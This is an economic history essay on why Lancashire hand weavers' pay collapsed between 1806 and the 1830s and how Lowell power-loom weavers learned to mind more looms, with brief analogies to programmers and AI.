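By the 1820s, hand weavers also had few ways to compete. Roberts's loom ran at 76 picks a minute, and a mill needed only 70 to match hand-woven cloth at 245d a piece. At the prices in Allen's calculation, printer's cloth would still have cost more to weave by hand than by power loom even if weavers had given up their whole scarcity premium and gone back to 70% of a labourer's wage. To keep the merchants' orders, they would have had to work for less than they had earned before the boom.

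## Why weavers' earnings fell, and when

By 1820 many hand weavers were already earning that little, although power looms wove only about a tenth of British cotton cloth. Most writers use figures from the statistician G. H. Wood, who in 1910 compiled a series of weekly earnings in the cotton industry from 1806 to 1862. In the version Acemoglu and Johnson give, a hand weaver earned 240d a week in 1806, 99d in 1820 and 75d in 1830. Factory workers, including spinners as well as power-loom weavers, earned 121d in 1806 and 124d in 1820. A hand weaver's pay was about twice a factory worker's in 1806, stayed higher until about 1815, and was a fifth lower by 1820.

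### What the pay bought

Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's 2007 price index, which shows consumer prices rising by about 10% between the early 1800s and the early to mid-1820s. Adjusted by that index, hand weavers' wages fell by well over half between 1806 and 1820, and factory workers' by about 10%. Acemoglu and Johnson also estimate that weavers' real wages ended up at about a quarter of their golden-age peak. This is harder to check because Wood's series starts after the peak. Weavers earned 99d a week in 1820, so with prices up 10%, the estimate requires a typical weaver to have earned about 30s a week in the best years, about 50% more than Wood's figure for 1806.

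The economist Gregory Clark has a rival price index with a lower peak around 1815 and a faster fall after 1820, which makes real wages look better from then on. He and Allen disagree partly about how much working families spent on bread and flour. Clark's first version used 18.5% of their spending, based in part on a political pamphlet of 1734, while Allen uses 28.5%. For workers whose money wages hardly moved, the choice of index can decide whether real wages appear to rise or fall. But Acemoglu and Johnson find the same collapse in weavers' real wages with either index.

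A committee of MPs who heard the weavers' petitions in 1835 did without an index. They listed what weavers received in each period, and how much food it would buy if they spent a quarter of it each on flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat:

| Period | Payment to the weaver | Food it bought |
|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26s 8d | 281 lb |
| 1804–11 | 20s | 238 lb |
| 1811–18 | 14s 7d | 131 lb |
| 1818–25 | 8s 9d | 103 lb |
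| 1825–32 | 6s 4d | 83 lb |
| 1832–34 | 5s 6d | 83 lb |

At the prices of 1797–1804, 26s 8d would have bought 100 lb of flour, 142 lb of oatmeal, 826 lb of potatoes or 55 lb of meat. The committee's measure takes a quarter of each, which comes to 281 lb, about 206 lb of it potatoes. It therefore mostly follows the price of potatoes, and no family would have bought food in those proportions. Between 1797–1804 and 1818–25, earnings fell by 67% and the food they would buy fell by 63%, so these foods had become about a tenth cheaper, whereas Allen's index shows prices in general rising by a tenth. That disagreement doesn't matter much when earnings had fallen by two thirds.

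The payment column is the weaker one. Acemoglu and Johnson read it as weekly income, but Chapman's *Lancashire Cotton Industry*, which reprints the table, treats the sums as prices for weaving that were at one extreme of the trade, though probably true of a large part of it. If Chapman is right, a weaver who wove more cloth in 1820 than in 1800 lost less income than the table suggests. Small improvements to the cottage loom may have helped weavers produce more, but they often complained that merchants were handing out longer warps for the same payment.

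Contemporary accounts fit the figures. An old Glasgow weaver, whom Bythell quotes in *Wages*, a chapter of his 1969 book, recalled in 1834 that weavers used to lay in enough meal, potatoes, cheese and butter at harvest to last until spring, and salted meat for the winter. By the 1830s the common food was water porridge and potatoes, and some weavers did not get enough even of that. John Fielden, an employer and MP, told the 1835 committee that very many weavers dressed in rags, slept on straw and had hardly any furniture, although most had full employment and often worked 16 hours a day. Fielden was promoting a legal minimum wage, but Chapman reports that the government commissioners who investigated the trade more critically from 1839 confirmed every detail.

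Weavers who also kept a small farm were among the worst off. They mostly did rough work and were the first to lose it when trade was slack. They also had to pay the local tax that supported the poor, including other weavers.

### How far to trust the figures

Merchants paid by the piece, so weekly earnings have to be estimated from how many pieces a weaver finished. In a second chapter called *Wages*, Bythell explains that piece rates can show what weavers earned only if output did not differ much between workers or over time, and in cotton weaving it differed enormously. Allen says that Wood and others who collected earnings usually recorded those of a "good" or an "ordinary" weaver. The 240d of 1806 is therefore best taken as the pay of a competent adult. Many weavers, including children and women who also kept house, would have earned less.

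Weavers' hours are also usually said to have risen, from four days a week in the golden age to six days of 14 to 16 hours by the 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson repeat this account with some caution. If a weaver worked the 47.5 hours of Allen's good weaver for 240d in 1806, and 84 hours for 75d in 1830, hourly pay would have dropped from about 5d to 0.9d. That is a fall of 82%, compared with 69% for weekly earnings. These hours are guesses at the two ends of the range, but if weavers did work longer, their hourly pay fell by more than Wood's series of weekly earnings shows.

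Some of the fall in average earnings may reflect changes in the weavers themselves. Chapman thought that the most alert weavers were moving to other work, that people who could hardly have found any other job were coming in, and that hunger and hopelessness made those who remained less efficient. These changes probably matter more for the 1830s than for the years before 1820, when the trade was still growing.

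Weavers also had a reason to understate their income. W. E. Hickson, one of the commissioners, warned that a weaver who wanted the government to step in had "no disposition to weaken his case" by listing everything he lived on. But some of the evidence comes from people without that motive. Guest, who admired the steam loom, reported in 1823 that the payment for weaving 24 yards of one kind of cambric had fallen from 31s 6d in 1800 to 12s in 1820. That 62% fall is close to the 59% fall in Wood's figures for weekly earnings between 1806 and 1820.

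Writers disagree about when the weavers prospered. Radcliffe dated the good years from 1788 to 1803, Acemoglu and Johnson from about 1780 to 1800, and Allen from 1793 to 1817. The commissioner for Scotland called the trade prosperous from 1785 to 1806, but thought that it began to decline around 1793 and collapsed after 1816. Some of the disagreement arises because the branches of weaving fared differently. The fustian weavers of Oldham were destitute while the muslin weavers were taking coaches. But Allen also writes in one place that weavers' fortunes turned after Waterloo, in 1815, and in another that their wages collapsed in the 1820s. The difference matters because power looms were rare in 1815 and common by the end of the 1820s.

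### Two falls, ten years apart

Wood's figure for weekly earnings fell by 165d, from 240d in 1806 to 75d in 1830, and about 85% of that fall (141d) had happened by 1820. Counting in pence slightly overstates how early the fall came, but pay still fell by 59% up to 1820 and by only another 24% in the next ten years. The larger fall therefore came while at least nine tenths of British cotton cloth was still hand-woven. The committee's food table shows a similar pattern. The food a week's pay would buy fell by 198 lb in all, and 150 lb of that had gone by 1811–18, though food was very expensive in some of those years.

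Wood also collected yearly figures for two places in Lancashire, and these show the dates more clearly:

| Year | Weekly earnings of a family of six near Colne | Left after loom repairs, rent and similar costs | Weaver near Oldham, for 63 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1814 | 52s | 46s 9d | 13s 9d |
| 1816 | 26s 10d | 21s 7d | 9s |
| 1820 | 23s 4d | 18s 1d | 9s |
| 1825 | 19s 1½d | 13s 10½d | 8s 9d |
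| 1826 | 11s 10d | 7s 7d | 6s 6d |
| 1830 | 13s 6d | 9s 3d | 5s |
| 1833 | 12s | 7s 9d | 4s 6d |

The Oldham column, which uses the same hours throughout, shows two separate falls in pay. Pay dropped by about a third between 1814 and 1816, then stayed between 8s 6d and 10s until 1825, except in 1817, when it went down to 6s 6d. It fell again in 1826 and never got back to its old level. The Colne family lost nearly half its earnings in the two years after 1814, and in 1826 alone it lost more than a third of what remained. Its costs hardly changed, so they rose from a tenth of its earnings in 1814 to more than a third in 1826. The 1835 inquiry also found that merchants made their biggest cuts in 1816, 1817, 1826 and 1829.

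These local series start in 1814, so they leave out the earlier decline, which the parliamentary evidence puts at 30% to 50% over the fifteen years to 1815. They also show that the 1820s were worse for some weavers than Wood's national figures suggest. In Oldham, only about half of the fall between 1814 and 1833 had happened by 1820.

The power loom can't have caused the fall in weavers' earnings in 1814–16, because mills had hardly begun to use it. It is a much more likely cause of the 1826 fall.

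### What pushed pay down before the machine

Hand weaving was easy to take up, and the high pay drew people in. By Wood's count, the number of hand weavers rose 30%, from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820. If merchants had spent the same total on weaving in both years, the extra weavers would have reduced each one's pay from 240d a week to 184d. Pay actually fell to 99d, so merchants' total weekly payments to hand weavers fell from about £184,000 to £99,000. Merchants must have found the extra cloth very hard to sell, or something else was also reducing what they would pay.

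Building workers' wages give a better idea of how much of the fall the end of the shortage could explain. Before the boom, on Allen's assumption, a weaver earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. In the 1820s builders' helpers in England earned about 27d a day, or 162d for a six-day week, 70% of which is 113d. So most of the drop from 240d to 99d is about what one would expect once an easily learned trade was no longer short of workers. In 1830 a hand weaver earned 75d a week, less than half of a helper's wage, which the end of the shortage does not explain.

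This conclusion depends on the 70% figure. If weavers and labourers earned about the same before the boom, as in the first version of Allen's study, then by 1820 weavers' earnings had already fallen well below their old level relative to labourers', and something besides the end of the shortage must have helped lower them.

Cloth prices were also falling, and because yarn made up most of the price of a piece, even a modest fall cut deeply into the weaver's share. On Allen's figures for printer's cloth, if yarn had cost the same, a 22% fall in the price would have cut the sum left for weaver and merchant by 59%, as much as earnings fell in Wood's figures. Yarn was also getting cheaper, so the actual fall in cloth prices must have been larger than 22%. But the falling price was not really a separate cause, since extra weavers, poor sales and machine-made cloth would all have lowered it.

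Merchants also competed by cutting pay and, according to Cottontown, undercut one another ruthlessly. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* puts most of the blame on small masters with little capital, and reports that many of the other employers would have accepted a minimum wage. Weavers then worked longer to keep up their income, but the extra cloth pushed the rate down further for all of them.

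The timing of the Colne and Oldham figures suggests the end of the war with France as another possible cause. Chapman doubted that the war explained the collapse, arguing that bad harvests, heavy taxes and disrupted trade had hurt nearly everyone, while the weavers suffered far more and kept getting poorer after 1815. This is a good argument against the war as the cause of the whole decline. It is a weaker argument against peace as the trigger for the first sharp drop, because a shock that other trades recovered from could have done lasting damage to a trade that already had too many workers.

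Peace also sent soldiers home, and some of them presumably took up weaving. Wood's figures can't show how many. His count of hand weavers rises by exactly 4,000 a year from 1801 to 1820, which strongly suggests that he had a few estimates and assumed steady growth between them, so a rush of new weavers in 1815 would not appear.

Cunningham reports that weavers in the west of Scotland felt competition from Irish migrants severely. That competition would have held down pay around Glasgow, and possibly in Lancashire too, but it seems unlikely to have halved a family's earnings near Colne in two years.

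### Could the power loom have mattered early?

Early power looms started with plain, coarse calico, so ten per cent of all cloth may have been a much larger share of the cloth they could weave. If such calico made up a third of British output in 1820 (a hypothetical figure), power looms would have woven 30% of it. That could have been enough to set the price. Weavers who lost calico orders would have looked for work on other cloths and pushed down pay there as well. Merchants could also threaten to use power looms before they owned any.

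This makes it likely that power looms were hurting some weavers by 1820. They do not explain the fall in pay before 1815. By the same calculation, they wove 3% of the calico in 1813, when weavers' pay had already been falling for years.

After 1820 there is a strong case that power looms lowered weavers' earnings. The number of people weaving in factories rose from 11,000 in 1820 to 49,000 in 1825, and the historian Edward Baines, writing in 1835, thought the number of power looms had grown fastest in 1824 and 1825. A financial crisis followed. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* describes the rising in east Lancashire in April 1826, when weavers broke power looms across the district. It says that between half and three quarters of hand weavers had too little work or none during the slump of 1825–27. Those who had work earned 5s to 8s a week, and bread and cheese had doubled in price.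 The account is written with strong sympathy for the weavers, but its pay figures fit those from Oldham.

The slump alone could explain why pay fell in 1826, but not why it stayed low when trade revived. After earlier slumps, weavers had won back at least some of their losses because merchants with new orders needed more weavers. After 1826, merchants could get the extra cloth from power looms. The historian E. H. Hunt, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought mechanisation after 1820 "most decisively forced down wages". This is too strong a claim about the whole fall since 1806, but it is a good explanation of why the second fall was permanent.

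The power loom explains less of the fall in cotton weavers' pay than the usual account suggests. It came into use before pay collapsed, but most of the fall came from the end of a shortage of weavers, and the loom then kept pay from recovering. Anyone who attributes a drop in programmers' pay after a hiring boom to AI would have to rule out the end of a similar shortage.

### The number of weavers fell much later

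Wood puts the number of hand weavers at 240,000 in both 1820 and 1831. The repeated figure is probably another rough estimate, though other sources also give 200,000 to 250,000 for the early 1830s. In east Lancashire the number peaked in the mid-1820s, when about 60,000 of the 150,000 inhabitants were hand weavers. The national number fell to 188,000 in 1835 and 135,000 in 1839. Allen's table, which draws on Wood, gives 60,000 for 1845 and 10,000 for 1860. The trade did not lose two fifths of its workers until the late 1830s, and by then weavers had been badly paid for about twenty years. This is where cotton most clearly fits the third step of the pattern, in which pay falls before the number of workers does.

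Hickson's account conflicts with Wood's figure for 1839. Hickson wrote in 1840 that, by universal testimony, almost as many hand looms were at work in cotton as ever. He thought the power loom had created a market for its own cloth and left demand for hand-woven cloth nearly unchanged. Perhaps he was counting looms that worked only part of the time, or perhaps Wood dates the start of the decline too early. The decline during the 1840s is not in doubt. Bythell writes in *The labour force* that the cotton hand weavers were effectively gone by the end of that decade, though Wood still counts 40,000 of them in 1850.

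E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, argued that the trade ended because weavers grew old and died without successors, or died early from poverty. Other historians have disputed both the date and the cause. Wood's and Allen's figures suggest that deaths in old age cannot have been the main cause of the decline. Between 1831 and 1845 the number of weavers fell by three quarters. If working lives lasted about 40 years and no one new had joined, ageing would have removed only about a third of them. Some weavers did die early, especially in 1826, but these deaths are unlikely to explain most of the remaining fall, so many weavers must have found other work.

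### Why weavers stayed

Historians have given two kinds of reason why weavers stayed in the trade. David Landes blamed "the obstinacy and tenacity of men" who would not give up their independence for better pay under factory discipline. Thompson described the same attachment more sympathetically. A weaving family worked together, ate when it chose, and could talk and sing at the loom. Going into a mill meant becoming a servant, and in Thompson's view weavers resisted it until poverty left them no choice. Bythell put more weight on the lack of other work, and thought that few weavers could leave until factory work of all kinds expanded in the cotton districts from the 1820s.

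The figures support Bythell for the early years. Between 1820 and 1831 factories added about 45,000 weaving jobs. Even if hand weavers had taken all of them, fewer than one in five could have moved. They got few, because mill owners mostly hired women and children to tend power looms, and in 1824 the only men in weaving factories were usually those who dressed the warps. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that enclosure, which turned common land into private fields, had also made it hard to return to farming. In many villages most people were weavers, so when pay fell they were all looking for other work at once.

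At first, weavers had little to gain by moving to factory work. In 1820 the Oldham weaver earned 9s for 63 hours, or about 1.7d an hour. Factory workers averaged 124d a week, which was also about 1.7d an hour if they worked 72 hours. The comparison is crude because the factory average mixes well-paid men with children, but it makes the weavers' decision to stay at home look less obstinate. By 1830 the weaver earned less than 1d an hour, far below the factory rate. Factory employment in cotton then grew from 187,000 in 1831 to 331,000 in 1850, and the hand weavers disappeared over the same two decades.

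Hand weavers did prefer independence, though. Chapman thought their feelings about the mills were part of the reason that the first power-loom weavers were nearly all women. Some factories used hand looms and paid more than weaving at home, and Cunningham reports that the weavers in them had little to complain of. A cottage weaver could have moved to one without learning anything new. Some may have found no place there or been too weak or slow for an employer to want them, but others probably preferred to stay at home. This preference seems to have kept weavers out of the jobs that existed, but the shortage of jobs did more to keep the trade crowded.

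Family earnings link these explanations. John Lyons's 1989 study of how Lancashire weaving families responded to falling pay found that women and children made up most of the early factory workforce. A family could therefore send a daughter to the mill and keep the father at the loom. Her wage let him keep weaving at a rate that could not have supported them both. From the outside, he looked as if he had refused to leave a dying trade, though his family had already started to leave it.

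Age mattered for the same reason. Mill owners began hiring young men only some years after they began hiring women, so a boy growing up in a weaving village in the 1830s could leave for mill work, which his father could not have done at the same age. An older weaver also had fewer working years left in which to benefit from learning a new trade.

Some cotton weavers could have switched to linen. Learning the work took a few days, and refitting the loom cost about 20s, which was more than three weeks' pay at 1830 earnings. Chapman reports that whole villages switched, but the poorest weavers could not spare the days or the money. Some were also in debt to their masters for advances and could not leave them.

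Charity and poor relief kept people alive through the worst years, as Bythell describes in *The problem of poverty*, another chapter of the same book. Many weavers in east Lancashire needed parish relief to top up their wages even in the better years before 1825. Without it, more weavers would have starved or gone elsewhere, so relief probably slowed the decline in their numbers. The government argued that more relief would only encourage employers to pay less. With so many weavers competing for work, it may have been partly right, but that was a poor reason to let people go hungry.

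Some weavers stayed because their work still paid. When the commissioners made their inquiry, the most skilled still earned at least as much as an ordinary weaver had in 1806. In 1840 people still doubted that machines would ever weave some kinds of cloth, particularly fashion goods and others that merchants ordered in small quantities. At the low end of the trade, hand weavers made blue and white striped and checked cloth for export at wages so low that a machine would not have saved money. In *The Last Shift*, a study of the decline of hand weaving in Lancashire, Timmins (1993) places the trade's long survival in the context of a country where steam-powered machinery had reached only a few industries even around 1850. Wood's last count, for 1862, lists 3,000 hand weavers in cotton and 452,000 factory workers.

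## What power-loom weavers had to learn and what they were paid

Many of those factory workers minded power looms. Economic historians have usually treated the power loom as a case of deskilling, a change that lets people with less training do work that used to need trained workers. Okazaki (2021), in *The Impact of Technological Change on Labor*, calls this the accepted view and argues against it, using records of factories that wove plain silk in Japan in the early twentieth century. The loom took over the hand weaver's movements, but workers still had to deal with empty shuttles and broken threads.

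The most common task was changing the shuttle, which held a bobbin of weft yarn that lasted only a few minutes. When the yarn ran out, the weaver stopped the loom, put in a shuttle with a full bobbin, restarted the loom, and then refilled and threaded the empty shuttle. Early looms kept running after the yarn ran out, so a weaver who was slow to notice had to wind the loom back, possibly by hundreds of picks (passes of the shuttle). Until the 1870s, most American mills did not use the weft fork, a device that stopped the loom when the weft ran out or broke. A shuttle could also stick in the cloth, and the next beat of the loom might then break hundreds of threads.

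The economic historian James Bessen, who once founded a software company, estimated how often these jobs came up and how long they took. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, used old weaving manuals, figures from loom makers, and timings by museum staff who still run antique looms. For a loom making 130 picks a minute, a normal speed in Massachusetts in 1835, his estimates work out roughly as follows:

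| Job | How often on one loom | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an empty shuttle | every 7 minutes of running | 12 seconds |
| Mend a broken weft thread | every 28 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Mend a broken warp thread | every 46 minutes | 1 minute |
| Take off the finished cloth | every 14 hours | 10 minutes |
| Put in a new warp | every 53 hours | 1 hour |
| Repair the damage from a stuck shuttle | every 96 hours | 50 minutes, with helpers |

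The two weft jobs took longer if the weaver had to wind the loom back first. All the jobs took longer if the weaver was busy at another loom when the trouble started.

### What a weaver's output depended on

Bessen's model of a weaver's output comes down to a multiplication:

yards per weaver-hour = looms per weaver × yards a loom weaves in an hour of running × share of the time it runs

Suppose a loom can weave 4 yards in an hour if it never stops. An experienced weaver who keeps it running 75% of the time makes 3 yards. A beginner might keep it running only 20% of the time and make 0.8 yards. With two of these looms each, the experienced weaver makes 6 yards an hour and the beginner 1.6.

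The share of time a loom runs depends on how long it goes between stops and how long each stop lasts. If the bobbin runs out after 5 minutes and the loom then stands idle for 1 minute, it runs for 5 minutes in every 6, or 83% of the time. If a beginner needs 5 minutes to notice the problem and fix it, the loom runs only half the time. Doubling the loom's speed raises output by only about 70%, because the bobbin then lasts 2½ minutes and a loom that still stands idle for 1 minute runs 71% of the time.

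The same arithmetic limits how many looms one person can mind. If each loom needs a minute of attention in every six, a weaver who could stagger the stops perfectly could mind six looms, and a seventh would add no cloth. In practice threads break at random, so two looms often stop at once and one has to wait. Bessen simulated this and found that extra looms soon brought little extra cloth. A mill could gain much from giving its weavers more looms only if the weavers got faster at these jobs or prevented some of the stops.

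### The Lawrence mill in Lowell

Lowell, Massachusetts, was the best-known American cotton town of the time. Its mills hired young women from farms and paid for schools, lectures and a library to attract them. Bessen studied one weaving room in a Lawrence Company mill there, using payroll records that the historians William Lazonick and Thomas Brush had transcribed. The records list each weaver's monthly output from December 1833 to December 1855. The room had 144 looms throughout, and the company kept the same looms until 1867, apart from possible small refits. This makes the room unusually well suited to separating the weavers' skill from improvements in the machines.

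In 1835 a weaver there minded 1.8 looms on average, and each loom made 3.9 yards an hour. By 1855 a weaver minded 3.4 looms, and each loom made 3.8 yards an hour. Output per weaver therefore rose from about 7 yards an hour to about 13, or 2.9% a year. Running the 144 looms took about 78 weavers at a time in 1835 and about 42 in 1855.

The number of looms per weaver at the mill rose by 86% between 1835 and 1855. Higher wages might have pushed the mill to use more machines and fewer people, but weavers' hourly pay rose only 9.6% in that time, and Bessen calculates that this would have raised looms per weaver by just over 1%.

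New inventions could also explain the rise in output. Lazonick and Brush found only two that might have mattered, an automatic adjustment of the warp's tension in 1835 and a better machine for preparing the cotton in 1844. To look for others, Bessen analyzed some 14,000 monthly records of individual weavers and found that output hardly rose over the years once he allowed for each weaver's experience and number of looms. The two known changes and any others together account for about 7% growth over twenty years, or at most 0.3% a year, while he attributes 2.5% a year to learning on the job.

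The 2.5% is partly an inference by elimination. The calculation takes the number of looms per weaver as given, so it directly shows that weavers in 1855 kept their looms running about as well as weavers in 1835 had, while watching nearly twice as many. It would not capture an invention that saved work while the loom was running. Bessen thinks this gap is small, since such work took a weaver with two looms only about three minutes an hour.

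These two decades also favour his argument most, because mills adopted few important inventions during them. Over the whole nineteenth century, output per American weaver grew by about 3.2% a year, and he attributes at least 1.5 percentage points of that to inventions and between 1.0 and 1.6 points to learning. The published version of the study, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012), describes the gain as better workers spending less time monitoring their looms.

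### The third loom

Early in 1842, during a depression, the Lowell mills tried different loom speeds and different numbers of looms per weaver. From June on, the Lawrence mill gave its weavers three looms instead of two. James Montgomery, who wrote about American cotton mills at the time, noted that the weavers could not keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15%. The looms took about a year and a half to return to their old speed and output, and by then the mill had lost about 15% of a year's output per loom.

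Most of these weavers were experienced, but they had never minded three looms. A third loom makes it more important to anticipate problems and plan which loom to go to next. Beginners' output fits this too, since new weavers took six months or longer to reach full speed on two looms, and longer still if they started on three or four. Bessen estimates that the mill lost about 2,800 yards of cloth training a beginner on two looms and 10,500 on three. From this he calculates that the mill should have lost 18% of a year's output per loom when it added the third loom, close to the 15% it actually lost.

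That is a long time for supposedly unskilled work. Okazaki quotes Bythell's remark that people thought three weeks was enough to teach a prisoner to weave plain calico by hand. The two periods aren't quite comparable, because the prisoner only had to make acceptable cloth, while the Lowell weaver had to match an experienced worker's speed. Still, factory weaving was probably not much easier to learn than plain hand weaving.

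Even on slower looms, a weaver with three made about a quarter more cloth than she had with two. Mills had not assigned three looms earlier because training was costly: the looms made less cloth while the weavers learned. By 1842 cloth had become much cheaper relative to wages, which made this loss easier to bear. Weavers were also staying longer, so the mill had more time to benefit from their training. In Bessen's model, the best number of looms per weaver rises with the wage and with the time she stays, and falls with the price the mill gets for weaving.

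According to Bessen's *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (2003), Lowell's weavers before 1842 were mostly literate farm girls who stayed only for a time. Afterwards the mills hired more local people, including Irish immigrants and workers who could not read. Literate workers learned faster, but local workers stayed longer, which was worth more to the mills in the end.

### What the third loom did to pay

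The mill paid experienced weavers by the piece. It kept the rate unchanged for a couple of months after June 1842, then cut it in August and again around the new year, by 28% in all. The number of looms per weaver had risen by half, so if each loom made as much cloth as before, a weaver's earnings would have risen by 8% (1.5 × 0.72 = 1.08).

But the looms did not make as much cloth at first. Taking the position before the change as 100, and assuming that output per loom fell by the same 15% as the speed, hourly earnings would have gone like this:

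| Period | Looms per weaver | Piece rate | Output per loom | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1842 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| June and July 1842 | 3 | 100 | 85 | 128 |
| 1843 | 3 | 72 | 85 | 92 |
| From early 1844 | 3 | 72 | 100 | 108 |

A rough calculation from the rates and speeds suggests that for about a year the weavers tended 50% more looms for less money than before.

### Were the weavers simply working harder?

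Caroline Ware in 1931 and Hannah Josephson in 1949 described the extra looms as exploitation in their histories. In their account, the mills could drive people harder because poor Irish immigrants, who were less able to resist, had replaced the New England farm girls. The economic historian Gregory Clark has made a related argument about countries. Around 1900, weavers in Britain and America minded many more looms than weavers in India, China or Japan, although nearly all used much the same machines. Clark thinks weavers in the more productive countries worked harder.

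Bessen replies that the arrival of the Irish can't explain why weavers accepted a third loom in 1842, because the workforce was still 95% New England-born and literate. He also argues that if the weavers had just been working harder, they would have worked hardest in June and July of 1842, when a third loom at the old piece rate offered the most extra money. Yet output did not clearly rise until early 1844, long after the rate had fallen. He doesn't think they held back on purpose, because an earlier walkout had failed and a slowdown made little sense before the mill had cut the rate. Against Clark, he says that learning explains the differences between countries at least as well as Clark's explanation does, and that years of service are a poor measure of learning, because weavers stop improving after a while unless the mill gives them more looms.

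The timing is good evidence, though slightly weaker than it looks, because the mills had slowed the looms. However hard the weavers worked in the summer of 1842, they could not have got the old output from each loom. The timing does show that the mill did not think they could cope at full speed until they had practised, and Montgomery saw them struggling.

Weavers at the Lawrence mill learned to tend more looms, which took skill, and they also had less time to rest. A yard of cloth needed about as many shuttle changes in 1855 as in 1835, but a weaver was making about 80% more yards. In 1835 each loom stood still for about 8 minutes an hour, so a weaver with two looms would have had her hands busy for less than 20 minutes of each hour. By 1855, with 3.4 looms, she would have been busy for closer to 40. Bessen allows that weavers with three looms may have put in more effort. His evidence mainly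 shows that effort alone would not have been enough.

### How long the pay took to rise

Weavers produced about 80% more cloth an hour in 1855 than in 1835 but earned only 9.6% more, so their pay per yard fell by about 40%. Unskilled men's wages in America rose by about 23% over the same period, so the weavers were falling behind labourers while learning a harder job.

In a *Harvard Business Review* article reposted in Low's *How Technology Has Affected Wages for the Past 200 Years* (2015), Bessen writes that weavers' hourly pay in Lowell changed little between 1830 and 1860 but had tripled by 1910. *Does the historical record suggest that today's wage stagnation is temporary?* (Past Speaks, 2015), a summary of the same research, reports that pay in 1900 was more than twice its 1860 level. Some of this was general wage growth, since unskilled American wages rose 2.3 times over the nineteenth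 century as a whole. But *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) adds that weavers' pay also rose sharply relative to other workers' late in the century.

In Lancashire, too, factory pay was slow to improve. Average weekly pay in cotton factories was almost the same in 1820 as in 1806. Allen describes British wages as stagnant through the first half of the nineteenth century and dates the rise in real wages from around the 1840s. That date is for the whole economy, and cotton workers may have waited longer. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, power-loom workers also worked in dangerous conditions.

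Lancashire weavers also minded fewer looms than American weavers once the Lowell mills had moved beyond two looms per weaver. Bessen argues that lower wages gave English mills less reason to train people on extra looms. By the early twentieth century, British unions were also resisting increases in the number of looms per weaver. British mills ran their looms faster instead, helped by cheaper energy.

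In Japan, higher pay seems to have come with power looms much sooner. Silk factories in Fukui, a prefecture on the Sea of Japan, had almost no power looms in 1905, but by 1914 more than 80% of their looms were powered. Okazaki finds that factories that adopted power looms paid significantly higher wages to both women and men. One worker minded two or three power looms, and output per worker was about 2.6 times as high as in factories without power. Rising wages were one reason factories bought power looms, so they may explain part of the link. Pay may also have risen quickly because the power loom was no longer new. By then Japanese makers sold one for 30 to 60 yen, a small fraction of the price of an imported loom, and mills elsewhere had spent decades learning how to run them.

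### When a new skill becomes well paid

Weavers at Lowell had a valuable skill by the mid-1840s but earned little extra for it until after 1860. Bessen attributes this to a lack of competition among employers for that skill. In the 1830s mills ran different versions of the machinery and organised the work differently, so experience at one mill was not necessarily worth much at the next. A weaver could not threaten to leave for better pay, so the mill had no need to offer it. She also had less reason to put effort into learning, and most newcomers left within months.

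After the Civil War, mills made their methods more alike, the first textile schools opened, and employers began to compete for experienced weavers. *Notes from Econtalk with James Besson* (2019), a listener's summary of an interview with him, reports that very few new hires had any experience in the 1830s, but almost all did by the 1880s.

One of Bessen's own estimates fits this explanation less well. Some weavers arrived at the Lawrence mill with enough experience to go straight onto piece rates, and he found that they were at first about as productive as a beginner after 80 days' work. Since beginners improved fastest in their first months, those 80 days probably covered a good part of the learning. The skill was therefore at least partly portable before the Civil War. Some of these weavers may have come from neighbouring Lowell mills with similar looms, or have worked at the Lawrence mill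 before, and either would reduce the conflict. But perhaps a portable skill was not enough, and mills also had to be short of people who had it.

Bessen says that growing investment in machinery, better opportunities for women, and unions also raised pay. He thinks unions mattered less, because studies find that union members earn only about 15% more than comparable workers. But that comparison could miss any effect unions had on pay across a whole industry.

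Individual workers could still earn more as they learned. Leunig (2003), in *Piece rates and learning*, studied the payroll of a mill in Holyoke, Massachusetts, from 1903 to 1912. Its spinners earned about 9 cents an hour at first and about 12 cents after two years. To check whether average pay rose only because less productive workers left, Leunig compared people who went on to stay for similar lengths of time. He found that the workers themselves had improved, though six of the 27 who stayed at least two years showed no real improvement. The mill gave beginners fewer machines and so less pay, and one experienced spinner could do the work of two new ones for the same total wages.

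A piece rate rewards a worker for being faster than her colleagues, but when everyone gets faster, the employer can lower the rate, as the Lawrence mill did in 1842 and 1843. Programmers who quickly learn to direct coding agents may likewise earn more, as Leunig's experienced spinners did, but they could lose that advantage once most of their colleagues have learned to do the same.

*Learning by Doing* (Bessen 2015) concludes that workers do eventually share in the gains from a new technology by acquiring the skills to use it, but that this can take years or decades. Pay rises when methods are standardized enough for people to learn them and many employers compete for those who have. At Lowell that took about half a century from the first American power looms of 1814, far too long for anyone who had been weaving by hand at the start. By then, the weavers who learned to mind a third loom in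 1842 would have been well into middle age, if they were still working.

Bessen thinks that law and policy can shorten the wait. In *James Bessen, Learning by Doing*, a review of his book, Carson and Hodges (2017) describe its example of the computer industry in the 1970s. Firms around Boston strictly enforced contracts that stopped staff from joining competitors, while programmers in Silicon Valley could leave and soon use what they knew at another company, and Boston's industry fell behind. Carson and Hodges also ask whether standard training can keep up when the amount a person has to know keeps growing, a question the book leaves open.

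## Who gained from cheaper cloth: jobs, wages and bargaining power

In 1855 the Lawrence mill ran its weaving room with little more than half the weavers it had needed twenty years earlier. But American textile mills as a whole kept hiring through the nineteenth century, because people were buying so much more cloth. Whether a labour-saving machine adds or removes jobs in an industry depends mostly on how much more people buy when the price falls.

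### When saving labour adds jobs

Suppose each worker makes A yards of cloth an hour, and mills compete so hard that the price of a yard follows the cost of the labour in it. If A doubles and wages stay the same, the price halves. Economists measure the buyers' response by the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. With "∝" meaning "changes in proportion to":

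price ∝ 1 ÷ A

cloth sold ∝ A^ε

jobs = cloth sold ÷ A ∝ A^(ε − 1)

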